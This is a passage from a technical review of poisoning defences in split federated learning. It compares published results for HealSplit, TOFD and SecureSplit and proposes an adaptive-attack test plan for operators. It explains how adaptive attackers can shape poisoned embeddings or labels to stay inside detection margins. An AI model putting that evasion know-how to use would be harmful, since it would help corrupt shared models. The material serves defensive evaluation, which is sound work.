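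Zaland and colleagues report that their protections reduce accuracy by only 2 to 2.5 percentage points. That is surprisingly little if each client has to predict its own label from an average of three unrelated images. Their published algorithm feeds individual embeddings to the server's layers, so it's unclear whether the experiments averaged embeddings as the text describes. Their system is also U-shaped, meaning that labels never leave the clients, so an operator who adopts it as designed can't run a consistency check on the server and has to rely on defences that work without labels.

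## What the published results show

Little published evidence supports HealSplit and TOFD, the two checks designed for split federated learning, and most of it comes from the same researchers. Xie and Lyu reported that HealSplit almost completely stopped a false-label attack. When they and a colleague retested it for the TOFD paper, its accuracy under false labels was almost 30 percentage points lower.

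### HealSplit's first test

Xie and Lyu trained ResNet-18 on MNIST for 100 epochs. They divided the images evenly among ten clients, two of them malicious. In their label-poisoning attack, malicious clients shift labels by a fixed number. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of the defences they compared. DnC removes the updates that stand out most along the direction in which the updates vary most.

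| Defence | No attack | Label poisoning | Poisoning impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.90 | 79.23 | 17.67 |
| Median | 93.84 | 80.44 | 13.40 |
| Krum | 96.66 | 82.95 | 13.71 |
| DnC | 97.27 | 80.43 | 16.84 |
| FLTrust | 96.52 | 55.56 | 40.96 |
| HealSplit | 97.17 | 96.72 | 0.45 |

HealSplit leads Krum, the next best defence, by almost 14 points, far more than the spread of about 0.7 points that Xie and Lyu report for each result.

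The damage to plain averaging is harder to explain. With evenly mixed data, two malicious clients out of ten can falsify only about 20% of the labels in each class. Jebreel and colleagues found that plain averaging still worked well on MNIST when 40% of clients were malicious, although their attackers swapped one class's label for another's. False labels may do more harm in split training, or the attack may have been stronger than its definition implies.

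FLTrust did much worse than no defence at all. Xie and Lyu argue that defences like it need complete model updates, which split federated learning divides between two servers. If so, the older defences were at a disadvantage, and outperforming them is weak evidence that HealSplit detects false labels well.

### The same defence with 100 clients

For the TOFD paper, Xie and colleagues trained the same kind of network on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They tested HealSplit against the same seven attacks as before. The table compares HealSplit's accuracy on evenly mixed data in the two papers.

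| What the malicious clients altered | 10 clients | 100 clients | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 96.86 | 91.28 | 5.58 |
| Weights | 95.99 | 91.86 | 4.13 |
| Embeddings | 96.75 | 93.59 | 3.16 |
| Labels | 96.72 | 67.17 | 29.55 |
| Inputs and embeddings | 93.88 | 80.34 | 13.54 |
| Weights and embeddings | 92.44 | 88.19 | 4.25 |
| Labels and embeddings | 93.88 | 49.53 | 44.35 |

The two largest falls are for the two attacks that include false labels. One would expect this if HealSplit's graph ignores labels, as its printed formulas imply. With non-IID data, HealSplit's accuracy under label poisoning was 54.56%, about 6 points above plain averaging.

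A generally harder test can't explain all of HealSplit's fall, because some other methods improved. Under label poisoning with 100 clients, plain averaging also fell, from 79.23% to 60.02%, but Krum rose from 82.95% to 89.80% and the median from 80.44% to 83.00%. HealSplit went from first of 11 methods to seventh of 13.

The larger number of clients may have made false labels harder for HealSplit to detect. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each client would hold about 6,000 with ten clients and about 600 with 100. The batch size also rose from 64 to 128, so one pass through a client's data took about 94 training steps in the first paper and about five in the second. Training on false labels for 94 steps may have changed a malicious client's first layers enough for the graph to distinguish its embeddings from those of honest clients, but after five steps they would still look similar.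 Neither paper tests this hypothesis.

Xie and Lyu varied the number of clients and found that HealSplit's accuracy stayed high, but their default attack altered inputs and embeddings, not labels. Even for that attack, accuracy was 13.54 points lower in the later test with 100 clients.

The two tests also differed in length, and the second ran for 300 epochs. HealSplit's settings, such as the number of neighbours in the graph, may have suited one test better than the other, but Xie and colleagues' table of settings doesn't list them. HealSplit's designers worked on both tests, so unfamiliarity with the defence is an unlikely explanation here, unlike in the later tests of VFLIP.

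Finding the cause would require rerunning the same code with 10 and 100 clients, changing the batch size and the number of epochs separately, and recording which embeddings the graph flags. If the graph flagged few false labels even with 10 clients, some other part of HealSplit must have produced the 96.72%. Until someone runs this test, a defender with many clients should plan on the lower figure.

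### Accuracy and poisoning impact give different rankings

TOFD did much better than HealSplit in the second paper, but its lead over the best older defences was small. The next table gives results for label poisoning with 100 clients. The accuracy without an attack is the published accuracy under attack plus the published poisoning impact. PRFL is a defence that uses similarity measures to decide which clients to trust.

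| Defence | Data | No attack | Label poisoning | Poisoning impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Uniform | 95.58 | 60.02 | 35.56 |
| Median | Uniform | 92.31 | 83.00 | 9.31 |
| Krum | Uniform | 93.92 | 89.80 | 4.12 |
| PRFL | Uniform | 93.88 | 90.95 | 2.93 |
| HealSplit | Uniform | 95.50 | 67.17 | 28.33 |
| TOFD | Uniform | 96.02 | 92.69 | 3.33 |
| Plain averaging | Non-IID | 93.63 | 48.53 | 45.10 |
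| Median | Non-IID | 91.52 | 87.78 | 3.74 |
| Krum | Non-IID | 88.21 | 86.44 | 1.77 |
| PRFL | Non-IID | 88.85 | 86.20 | 2.65 |
| HealSplit | Non-IID | 93.28 | 54.56 | 38.72 |
| TOFD | Non-IID | 92.48 | 89.95 | 2.53 |

TOFD has the highest accuracy under attack on both uniform and non-IID data. PRFL ranks ahead of it by poisoning impact on uniform data, as does Krum on non-IID data. Across all seven attacks and both kinds of data, TOFD ranks first in all 14 comparisons by accuracy and in 10 by poisoning impact.

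Attacks had little impact on Krum's accuracy on non-IID data, but that accuracy was already 5.42 points below plain averaging's without any attack. TOFD's was only 1.15 points below. Accuracy under attack therefore deserves more weight than impact when choosing a defence, because it reflects both the loss from the defence itself and the loss from the attack.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. PRFL leads TOFD by 0.40 points in poisoning impact, and Krum leads it by 0.76. Xie and colleagues give no spread for these results, but they give one of 0.6 to 0.8 points for TOFD's accuracy on MNIST. The median's results also look erratic. Under attack, it was almost 5 points more accurate on non-IID data than on uniform data, although non-IID data usually makes its task harder. If single results can vary by that much, TOFD's accuracy lead of about 2 points over the next best defence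 might disappear if the experiment were repeated.

TOFD should also detect this attack easily, because shifting every label moves a client's average far from the reference. PRFL, Krum and the median don't compare embeddings with labels, yet at least one of them came within 2.2 points of TOFD on each kind of data. On this evidence, checking embeddings against labels adds little protection on MNIST when label poisoning is the only attack.

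### Combined attacks and ablations

TOFD's lead is larger when malicious clients falsify labels and also alter their embeddings. TOFD reached 83.70% on uniform data, 5.25 points more than second-placed Krum. On non-IID data it reached 80.48%, 5.26 points more than the median.

These larger leads are weak evidence of how well TOFD handles false labels. When only embeddings were altered, Krum did worse than no defence, losing 16.01 points on uniform data while plain averaging lost 3.71. Adding false labels did Krum no further harm, as it lost 15.47 points under the combined attack. TOFD's advantage over Krum therefore comes mainly from resisting altered embeddings.

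Two attacks together didn't always do more damage than one. Plain averaging on uniform data reached 18.56% when malicious clients altered only their weights, and 65.72% when they also altered embeddings. Xie and Lyu had found the same pattern with ten clients, where the figures were 44.74% and 68.22%. When a client uses both attacks, one may weaken or replace part of the other, so these results don't show what two full-strength attacks would do together.

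Both papers include ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of a defence at a time. All these tests used the attack on inputs and embeddings, so they don't show which parts protect against false labels. The complete TOFD reached 85.81% on uniform MNIST data and 81.79% on non-IID data. Without the sample filter, these figures fell to 77.20% and 71.53%. When Xie and colleagues replaced the margin that TOFD calculates for each class with a global average, the figures were 80.50% and 74.48%.

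Removing distillation lowered HealSplit's accuracy on MNIST the most, from 93.88% to 74.38%. Distillation is the step in which two teacher networks train the student that approves artificial embeddings. Removing only the debiasing teacher lowered accuracy to 87.34%, and removing only the vanilla teacher lowered it to 90.99%. Xie and Lyu didn't test HealSplit without its graph, or a simpler version that discards flagged embeddings instead of replacing them. Testing the simpler version would show whether the artificial embeddings help enough to justify the extra computation. They may even do harm when the student is poorly trained.

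Xie and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients on non-IID data, again with altered inputs and embeddings. As the share rose from 5% to 25%, TOFD's accuracy fell from 91.04% to 79.09% and HealSplit's from 89.79% to 73.79%. They didn't test shares above 25%. TOFD uses medians, so it should fail once malicious clients are a majority in a class.

### A benchmark of update-based defences

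An independent benchmark could show whether such results hold up outside the designers' own tests. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a large one for ordinary federated learning. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations, using MNIST and CIFAR-10, uniform and non-IID data, and two training algorithms. All 17 defences work on model updates. The benchmark doesn't include split federated learning or checks of embeddings against labels, so it can't confirm or contradict the results for HealSplit and TOFD.

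The results show how much the ranking of older defences depends on the dataset. The table gives the average attack success rate, in percent, over seven attacks that involve poisoned data: label flipping and six backdoors.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Median | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Krum | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| FLTrust | 18.8 | 46.3 |
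| FLAME | 22.2 | 17.9 |

FLTrust was the best defence on MNIST, but almost half of the attacks succeeded against it on CIFAR-10. Krum did well on CIFAR-10, but its average accuracy was lower, at 61.8% compared with 64.2% for plain averaging.

Label flipping was a weak attack in this benchmark. Its success rate, averaged over the defences, was 26.6% on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.3% and 74.2% for BadNets, a simple backdoor attack. A defence's average over seven attacks can therefore give little indication of how well it handles false labels, and the main tables don't give label-flipping results for each defence.

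Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence was robust on non-IID data. For example, under attacks on model updates, when clients took one training step per round, DnC averaged 95.1% accuracy on uniform MNIST data but 66.1% on non-IID data.

### What to look for in a new result

Readers can judge a new consistency check by five kinds of evidence. The HealSplit and TOFD papers provide most of these only in part.

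| Evidence | HealSplit | TOFD |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for false labels | Yes, overall accuracy on MNIST | Yes, overall accuracy on MNIST, uniform and non-IID |
| Share of honest samples or clients flagged | Not given | Not given |
| Repeated runs | Spreads for the main results and ablations | Spreads for the ablations only |
| Larger tasks | CIFAR-10 and skin images, mostly in charts | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and skin images, mostly in charts |
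| Independent replication | None; the designers' own retest gave worse results | None |

A new paper should report results for false labels separately, because HealSplit's weakness shows up only there. It should also cover swaps between two classes, since both papers define label poisoning as a shift. Overall accuracy can hide the damage from a swap, so it should report accuracy for each class. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) give the same advice in *Decoding FL Defenses*, after reviewing 50 papers on defences. They also recommend measuring accuracy for each client, which only 4% of those papers did.

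Khan and colleagues regard label flipping as a naive attack and criticise about 40% of the papers for relying on such simple attacks. A good result against label flipping does not show that a defence can stop stronger attacks. But a defence built for stronger attacks can fail against label flipping, so an operator whose clients might lie about labels still needs results for it.

Xie and colleagues report the share of malicious embeddings that TOFD detects, but that figure means little without the rate of false flags, because a server that flagged every embedding would score 100%. TOFD loses little accuracy when there is no attack, which suggests that it doesn't discard much useful data overall. However, it could be discarding most of what one unusual hospital sends, with little effect on average accuracy.

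Repeated runs would show which small leads are real, but tests on larger tasks matter too, as Khan and colleagues' experiments show. About 30% of the papers they reviewed used only MNIST. With 20% of clients malicious, their attacks on a model that used the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. They also tested FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates differ from what earlier rounds predict. It found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, a set of characters written by 3,400 people, where honest clients differ more from one another.

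The same applies to how unevenly a test divides the data. Researchers often control this with a number, κ, and a smaller κ makes the clients' data differ more. TOFD's main non-IID results use κ = 1, which is fairly mild. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack from 80% to 59%. Xie and colleagues report that TOFD stayed stable at values down to 0.1, but those tests used altered inputs and embeddings.

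Results on larger tasks also need a sensible baseline. HealSplit reached 72.27% accuracy under its default attack on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 skin lesion images. About two thirds of those images show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would be right about 67% of the time. Accuracy for each type of lesion would show whether the model had learned to recognise the dangerous ones.

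The lack of replication may be the easiest gap to close. Zhang and colleagues have published the code for their benchmark, which they designed so that others can add attacks and defences. Adding split training would take more work, but other researchers could then run HealSplit and TOFD under identical conditions.

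## Testing the check against an attacker who knows it

Most published tests use attackers who don't account for the server's checks. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs its submissions to pass. Any check's effectiveness against such an attacker depends on how much those submissions still differ from honest ones.

### A limit that holds for any check

Suppose that honest submissions follow a distribution $P$ and poisoned ones a distribution $Q$, where a submission is an embedding together with its label. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, define the total variation distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

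$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|$$

A check flags every submission that falls in some region $B$. Its detection rate is $Q(B)$ and its false-alarm rate is $P(B)$, so

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0.1 and the operator tolerates 1% false alarms, the check can detect at most 11% of poisoned submissions. A better statistic or a larger network can't raise this limit.

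Plain label flips leave a large difference for the check to detect. In the earlier two-class example, with class centres 4 standard deviations apart, the total variation distance between honest A embeddings and B embeddings labelled A is 0.95. The stricter threshold in that example detected 97.4% of the false labels and flagged 8.3% of the honest samples, a difference of 0.89. An attacker who could reduce the offset from 4 to 0.25 standard deviations would reduce the total variation distance to 0.1.

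Most checks detect less than the limit of 11%. At an offset of 0.25, even the best test with a 1% false-alarm rate detects only 1.9% of poisoned embeddings. A check can come close to 11% only if about a tenth of the poisoned submissions are unmistakable and the rest look honest.

A check can also lose information before it decides. Kontorovich (2024) notes in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* that processing two distributions in the same way never increases the distance between them. If a client sends ordinary embeddings with flipped labels, a check that ignores labels, as HealSplit's graph seems to, therefore starts with a distance of zero between the client's embeddings and honest ones. The distance grows only if training on the false labels changes the client's layers.

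### Combining evidence from one client

The limit of 11% applies to single submissions, but a server receives many embeddings from each client and can judge them together. For $n$ independent embeddings, each at distance $\delta$, an inequality that Kontorovich uses implies that the combined distance is at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^n$$

For ten embeddings at a distance of 0.1, this is 0.65, which raises the limit on detection to 66%. A step in Avital and colleagues' proof also implies that the combined distance is at least $1 - e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, which is 0.99 for 1,000 embeddings at the same distance. Some test must then make almost no errors, although the server still has to find it.

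The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the last column, the attacker shifts all its embeddings by 0.25 standard deviations in the same direction, and the server uses the best possible test.

| Embeddings from the client | Limit on detection | Detection with a steady shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 66% | 6% |
| 100 | 100% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% |

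Evidence builds up more slowly, and the server has more trouble detecting the attack, when an attacker slightly changes the frequency of a common feature than when they add a rare mark that never appears in honest data. Kontorovich compares two such attacks that look the same one sample at a time. Suppose a client sends 100 embeddings, each at a distance of 0.01 from honest data. If 1% of its embeddings carry the mark, the combined distance is 0.63. If the attack instead raises the frequency of a common feature from 49.5% to 50.5%, the combined distance is at most 0.1.

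These calculations assume independent samples. Clients train on the same images in every pass, so ten passes over 100 images give the server much less evidence than 1,000 different images. An attacker who controls many clients can also spread the poison so thinly that no client supplies much evidence.

Non-IID data limit the test more severely. An honest hospital whose scanner shifts its embeddings by 0.25 produces the same evidence as the attacker in the table, and after 1,000 embeddings the test will flag it just as reliably. More data helps the server establish only that a client is unusual. If the server has to accept unusual honest clients, an attacker can go undetected by resembling one of them.

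### What a client can fake, and what that costs it

In split federated learning, the client runs its own encoder, so the server can't verify that an embedding came from a real input. Even proof that the client ran the agreed layers wouldn't help much, because the client could have run them on any image and attached any label. A client that holds some honest data also knows roughly what honest embeddings look like, so it can make its submissions as plausible as it likes.

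But a plausible submission may do little harm, because the main server trains on the same pairs that it checks. If a malicious client's pairs had exactly the same distribution as honest ones, the server's layers would learn the same thing from them on average.

A simple bound extends this argument to submissions that are only nearly plausible. Suppose that no example's gradient is longer than $G$, and that attackers supply a share $a$ of the accepted pairs, at a distance $\delta$ from honest ones. In one training step, the attackers can move the average gradient for the server's layers by at most

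$$2\,a\,\delta\,G$$

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, where a poisoned pair's gradient points opposite to that of the honest pair it replaces. With 20% of the pairs and a distance of 0.1, the attackers can move the average by 0.04$G$. If their pairs did not have to look plausible, they could move it by 0.4$G$, ten times as much.

This limit applies to a single step, so small pushes in a consistent direction can still add up, as with a drifting reference. A change that is small on average can also seriously harm the model's performance on particular inputs. VILLAIN's backdoor usually succeeded with 1% of the examples poisoned, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker lowered accuracy by about 6% with a label-flipping budget of 0.1%. The limit also covers only the server's layers. A client can send plausible embeddings to the main server and altered layers to the fed server, so the fed server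 needs its own defence, which examines model updates.

The theory behind TOFD doesn't settle how much harm is left either. Xie and colleagues bound the error that poisoned samples can add to the server's gradient. The only part of their bound that depends on missed samples is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau_k \Lambda_k}}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\tau_k$ is the sample threshold for class $k$, $\Lambda_k$ limits the spread of honest embeddings, and $\alpha$ is the largest share of malicious samples that the filter misses. This part only doubles as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.5, and the bound stays above zero even if the filter misses nothing. It also contains constants that Xie and colleagues don't measure. For now, only experiments with adaptive attackers can show how much harm a plausible attacker can do.

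### How the four defences fared

Three of the four defences that inspect embeddings during training have a published test against an attacker who knows the defence. In each case, the defence's designers also designed the attack.

| Defence | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit | The filter's centre and radius | The strength of its trigger | Attack success and accuracy, in tables |
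| TOFD | The margin for each class | How far it shifts the accepted embeddings of a class | Accuracy, only in a chart |
| HealSplit | The scores from the graph | How closely its scores match those of clean embeddings | Accuracy, only in a chart |
| ProtoGuard-SL | No adaptive test in the main experiments | – | – |

Dou and colleagues give the most detail. Their attacker knows everything about SecureSplit and searches for the strongest trigger that can pass the filter. The table shows attack success rates with one malicious client out of four.

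| Dataset | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, VFLIP | Adaptive attack, SecureSplit | VILLAIN, SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| MNIST | 94% | 19% | 5% | 2% |
| CINIC-10 | 78% | 32% | 7% | 4% |
| ImageNette | 78% | 20% | 7% | 6% |

The adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence, succeeded only 1 to 3 percentage points more often than VILLAIN. But with three malicious clients out of eight, it succeeded 14% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 4% for VILLAIN. Accuracy didn't suffer. On CIFAR-10 with one malicious client, it was 87% under the adaptive attack with SecureSplit and 83% without a defence.

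These results are hard to reconcile with the attack's design. The search keeps only triggers that pass the filter, so most of the poisoned embeddings should end up in the training data. The same attack succeeded 79% of the time on CIFAR-10 without the filter. If the embeddings passed, the success rate should have stayed high unless the search had made the trigger very weak.

One possible explanation is that the attacker's search didn't predict the filter's decisions. SecureSplit compresses the embeddings with UMAP, which arranges all of them together, so changing some can move the others. An embedding that passed during the search might fail when the server recalculates the arrangement. The search also assumes that a stronger trigger always lies further from the centre, which UMAP doesn't guarantee. Alternatively, the attacker may have used a stronger trigger when there was no filter to pass.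 Dou and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by reporting the chosen trigger strengths and the share of poisoned embeddings that passed. Without those figures, the low success rates could mean that the attack failed to adapt.

The attack is also narrow, because it changes only the strength of the trigger. It uses more information than a real client would have, since the centre and radius depend on every client's embeddings. An attacker who had less information but could change more than the trigger's strength might do better.

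The adaptive attacker against TOFD keeps its effect on each class within the margin that the second test allows, so it looks like an honest client with unusual data. Xie and colleagues tested this attack on five datasets and report that it partly evades the sample filter and that its effects build up as the server combines the clients' models. They also report that TOFD still outperformed the strongest older defences, but they give no figures for the loss of accuracy or the detection rate.

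Under TOFD's rules, an attacker who stays within the margin for a class should evade TOFD completely in that class, because the sample filter doesn't apply to readmitted clients. The margin limits each client, because one that shifts the accepted embeddings further becomes a suspect again. But TOFD measures each suspect's effect separately, so the margin doesn't limit the combined effect of several malicious clients.

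The adaptive attacker used to test HealSplit makes its poisoned embeddings score as much like clean ones as possible. Xie and Lyu report a "noticeable performance drop" under this attack but give the values only in a chart. They say HealSplit still did better than the strongest existing defences on several datasets. Poisoned embeddings that pass the check also affect the rest of the defence, because HealSplit treats them as clean and uses them to train the networks that generate and approve replacements. The attacker would need every client's embeddings to calculate the scores exactly, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker gets them.

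Neither Xie and Lyu nor Xie and colleagues say whether their adaptive attackers falsified labels. This omission matters most for HealSplit. Its accuracy fell sharply in the later test with ordinary false labels, so a client that flips labels may not need to adapt to it.

Shui and colleagues criticise earlier defences as weak against adaptive attacks, but their main experiments test ProtoGuard-SL only against three existing attacks that don't take it into account. Their results at different filter settings suggest that the defence may depend on discarding at least as large a share of the class as the attacker poisons, so an adaptive attacker might start by poisoning a larger share than the filter discards. A test in which the attacker knows the filter setting and chooses how much of the class to poison would show whether the defence has this weakness.

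The designers have a conflict of interest in all three adaptive tests. If they find a strong attack, they have to repair the defence or give it up, so they have little incentive to keep looking. Independent researchers haven't yet published attacks on these four defences, and a weak attack by the designers is no substitute for independent testing.

### A game between attacker and defender

An operator also has to decide whether a check is worth running, and an attacker whether to attack at all. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) models both decisions as a game. In its setting, vehicles broadcast safety messages about their position, speed and acceleration, and train a shared model to recognise false messages. There is no central server, so each vehicle averages its model with those of the vehicles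 it can reach.

The attacker alters 10% of the genuine messages on each compromised vehicle to resemble false ones but keeps their "benign" labels. The model then learns to accept false messages of that kind, while its overall accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changes.

The defence is a consistency check on raw features instead of embeddings. For every message labelled "benign", it combines five measurements:

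- how much closer the message lies to the average malicious message than to the average benign one
- how many of its features have values typical of extreme malicious messages
- how many of its 11 nearest neighbours carry the label "malicious"
- how large the model's loss is if the label is "benign"
- how many other messages are nearly identical to it.

The check adds these measurements up with fixed weights, the largest for the first, and flags messages whose total is more than 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. It relabels the highest-scoring messages as malicious, up to a set number, and may delete others. Relabelling turns a poisoned message into a useful example of a false one, but it gives an honest message a false label.

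In the game, the defender chooses whether to run the check and the attacker chooses whether to attack. Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the check and $r_D$ the rate with it, so the check lowers the rate by $\Delta = r_A - r_D$. The attacker's payoff is the success rate minus the cost of attacking, $c_A$. The defender's loss is the success rate plus the cost of the check, $c_D$. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

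| Cost of attacking | Cost of the check | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Above $r_A$ | Any | No attack and no check |
| Below $r_D$ | Below $\Delta$ | Attack and check |
| Below $r_A$ | Above $\Delta$ | Attack without a check |
| Between $r_D$ and $r_A$ | Below $\Delta$ | Both sides choose at random |

In the last case, attacking pays only when the check is off, and the check pays only when there is an attack. Neither side can therefore settle on one choice, and they attack and defend with the probabilities

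$$p_A = \frac{c_D}{\Delta}, \qquad p_D = \frac{r_A - c_A}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the check and 10% with it, attacking costs 0.30, and the check costs 0.14. The attacker then attacks 20% of the time, the defender runs the check 71% of the time, and the defender's average loss is 0.16. This assumes both sides choose at the same time. If the defender announced that the check would always run, and the attacker believed it, attacking would no longer be worthwhile. The defender would then lose only the cost of the check, 0.14.

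Sagduyu and colleagues assume that both sides know all the costs and success rates, and that the attack stays the same whether or not the check runs. The second assumption matters more here. If an adaptive attacker could raise the attack's success rate against the check from 10% to 50% at the same cost, the attacker would always do better by attacking. The equilibrium would become "attack and check", and the defender's loss would rise from 0.16 to 0.64. A success rate measured with a fixed attack can therefore make the check look like a deterrent when it isn't one. Sagduyu and colleagues publish their success rates only in charts.

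Each vehicle also runs the check once, on its own data, before training begins. This can catch false data that an outsider has fed to an honest vehicle, but a dishonest vehicle could skip the check.

### A test plan for operators

An operator can run an adaptive test on a copy of the system, with its own data and an artificial attacker. Ideally, the people who design the attack won't have built or chosen the defence. They should test at least four levels of attacker knowledge.

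| Level | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| Unaware | Nothing about the check |
| Informed | The method, and what honest embeddings look like in its own data |
| With feedback | The same, plus which of its submissions the server accepted |
| Full knowledge | The reference, the threshold and the other clients' embeddings |

The third level is realistic in split federated learning because the server returns no gradient for a sample it discards, so a client can tell which samples failed. Testing should start with an attacker who has full knowledge. If the check withstands that attacker, tests at the other levels will probably add little beyond confirming that the attack works as intended. If the check fails, those tests show how much protection depends on keeping the settings secret.

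At each level, the attacker should be able to change anything a real client controls, including labels, embeddings and the layers it sends to the fed server. The test should also include attacks that only falsify labels, the case that exposed HealSplit's weakness.

The operator should set the share of malicious samples separately for each class and raise it until the check fails. Suitable steps might be 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of a class's samples, with the malicious samples coming first from a few clients and then from many.

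Each test should last as long as real training, with attacks that begin in the first round, halfway through and near the end. In the earlier drift example, the reference took 40 rounds to reach the other class, so a 20-round test would have ended with it only halfway there.

**Metrics.** The operator should measure the following with the check on and off, both with and without an attack:

- attack success rate, and recall for every class
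- overall accuracy, from which the poisoning impact follows
- detection rate, together with the false-alarm rate for each honest client
- the share of accepted samples that are poisoned
- the gap between the reference and the embeddings of trusted examples.

The honest clients in the test should be as varied as the real ones. The operator should also run the same attacks against a simple defence such as Krum, which performed almost as well as TOFD against false labels on MNIST.

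The total variation distance can help to explain a failure. The operator trains a classifier to tell poisoned submissions from honest ones, using equal numbers of each, and measures its accuracy on new examples. Avital and colleagues give the best possible accuracy as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big)$$

An accuracy of 90% means the distance is at least about 0.8. If the check misses most of those submissions, a better statistic or threshold could probably catch more of them. An accuracy of 55% suggests a distance near 0.1, so adjusting the threshold is unlikely to help, though a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

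The operator should decide what counts as failure before the first run. For example, the check could count as failing if any class loses more than 5 points of recall, a backdoor succeeds more than 5% of the time, or the server excludes more than 1% of honest clients. One breach of these limits, reproduced in a second run, is enough to stop testing and revise the defence. To pass, the check should stay within the limits for an agreed amount of testing, such as 200 versions of the attack, with the last 50 doing no more harm than earlier ones.

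If the check stops the strongest attack in all of 20 independent runs, its true failure rate against that attack could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes 59 runs without a failure to bring that figure below 5%. An operator who can't do that many full runs can first try attacks on recorded embeddings and save the full runs for the ones that get past the check.

Real training needs a stopping rule too. The server could pause if recall on trusted examples falls by more than the agreed limit, or if the gap between the reference and the trusted embeddings grows for ten rounds in a row. It should keep copies of the model from before the gap began to grow, since the latest copy may already be poisoned. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the cut layer, the encoder, the threshold or the mix of clients, because each of these changes alters what an attacker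 can get past the check.
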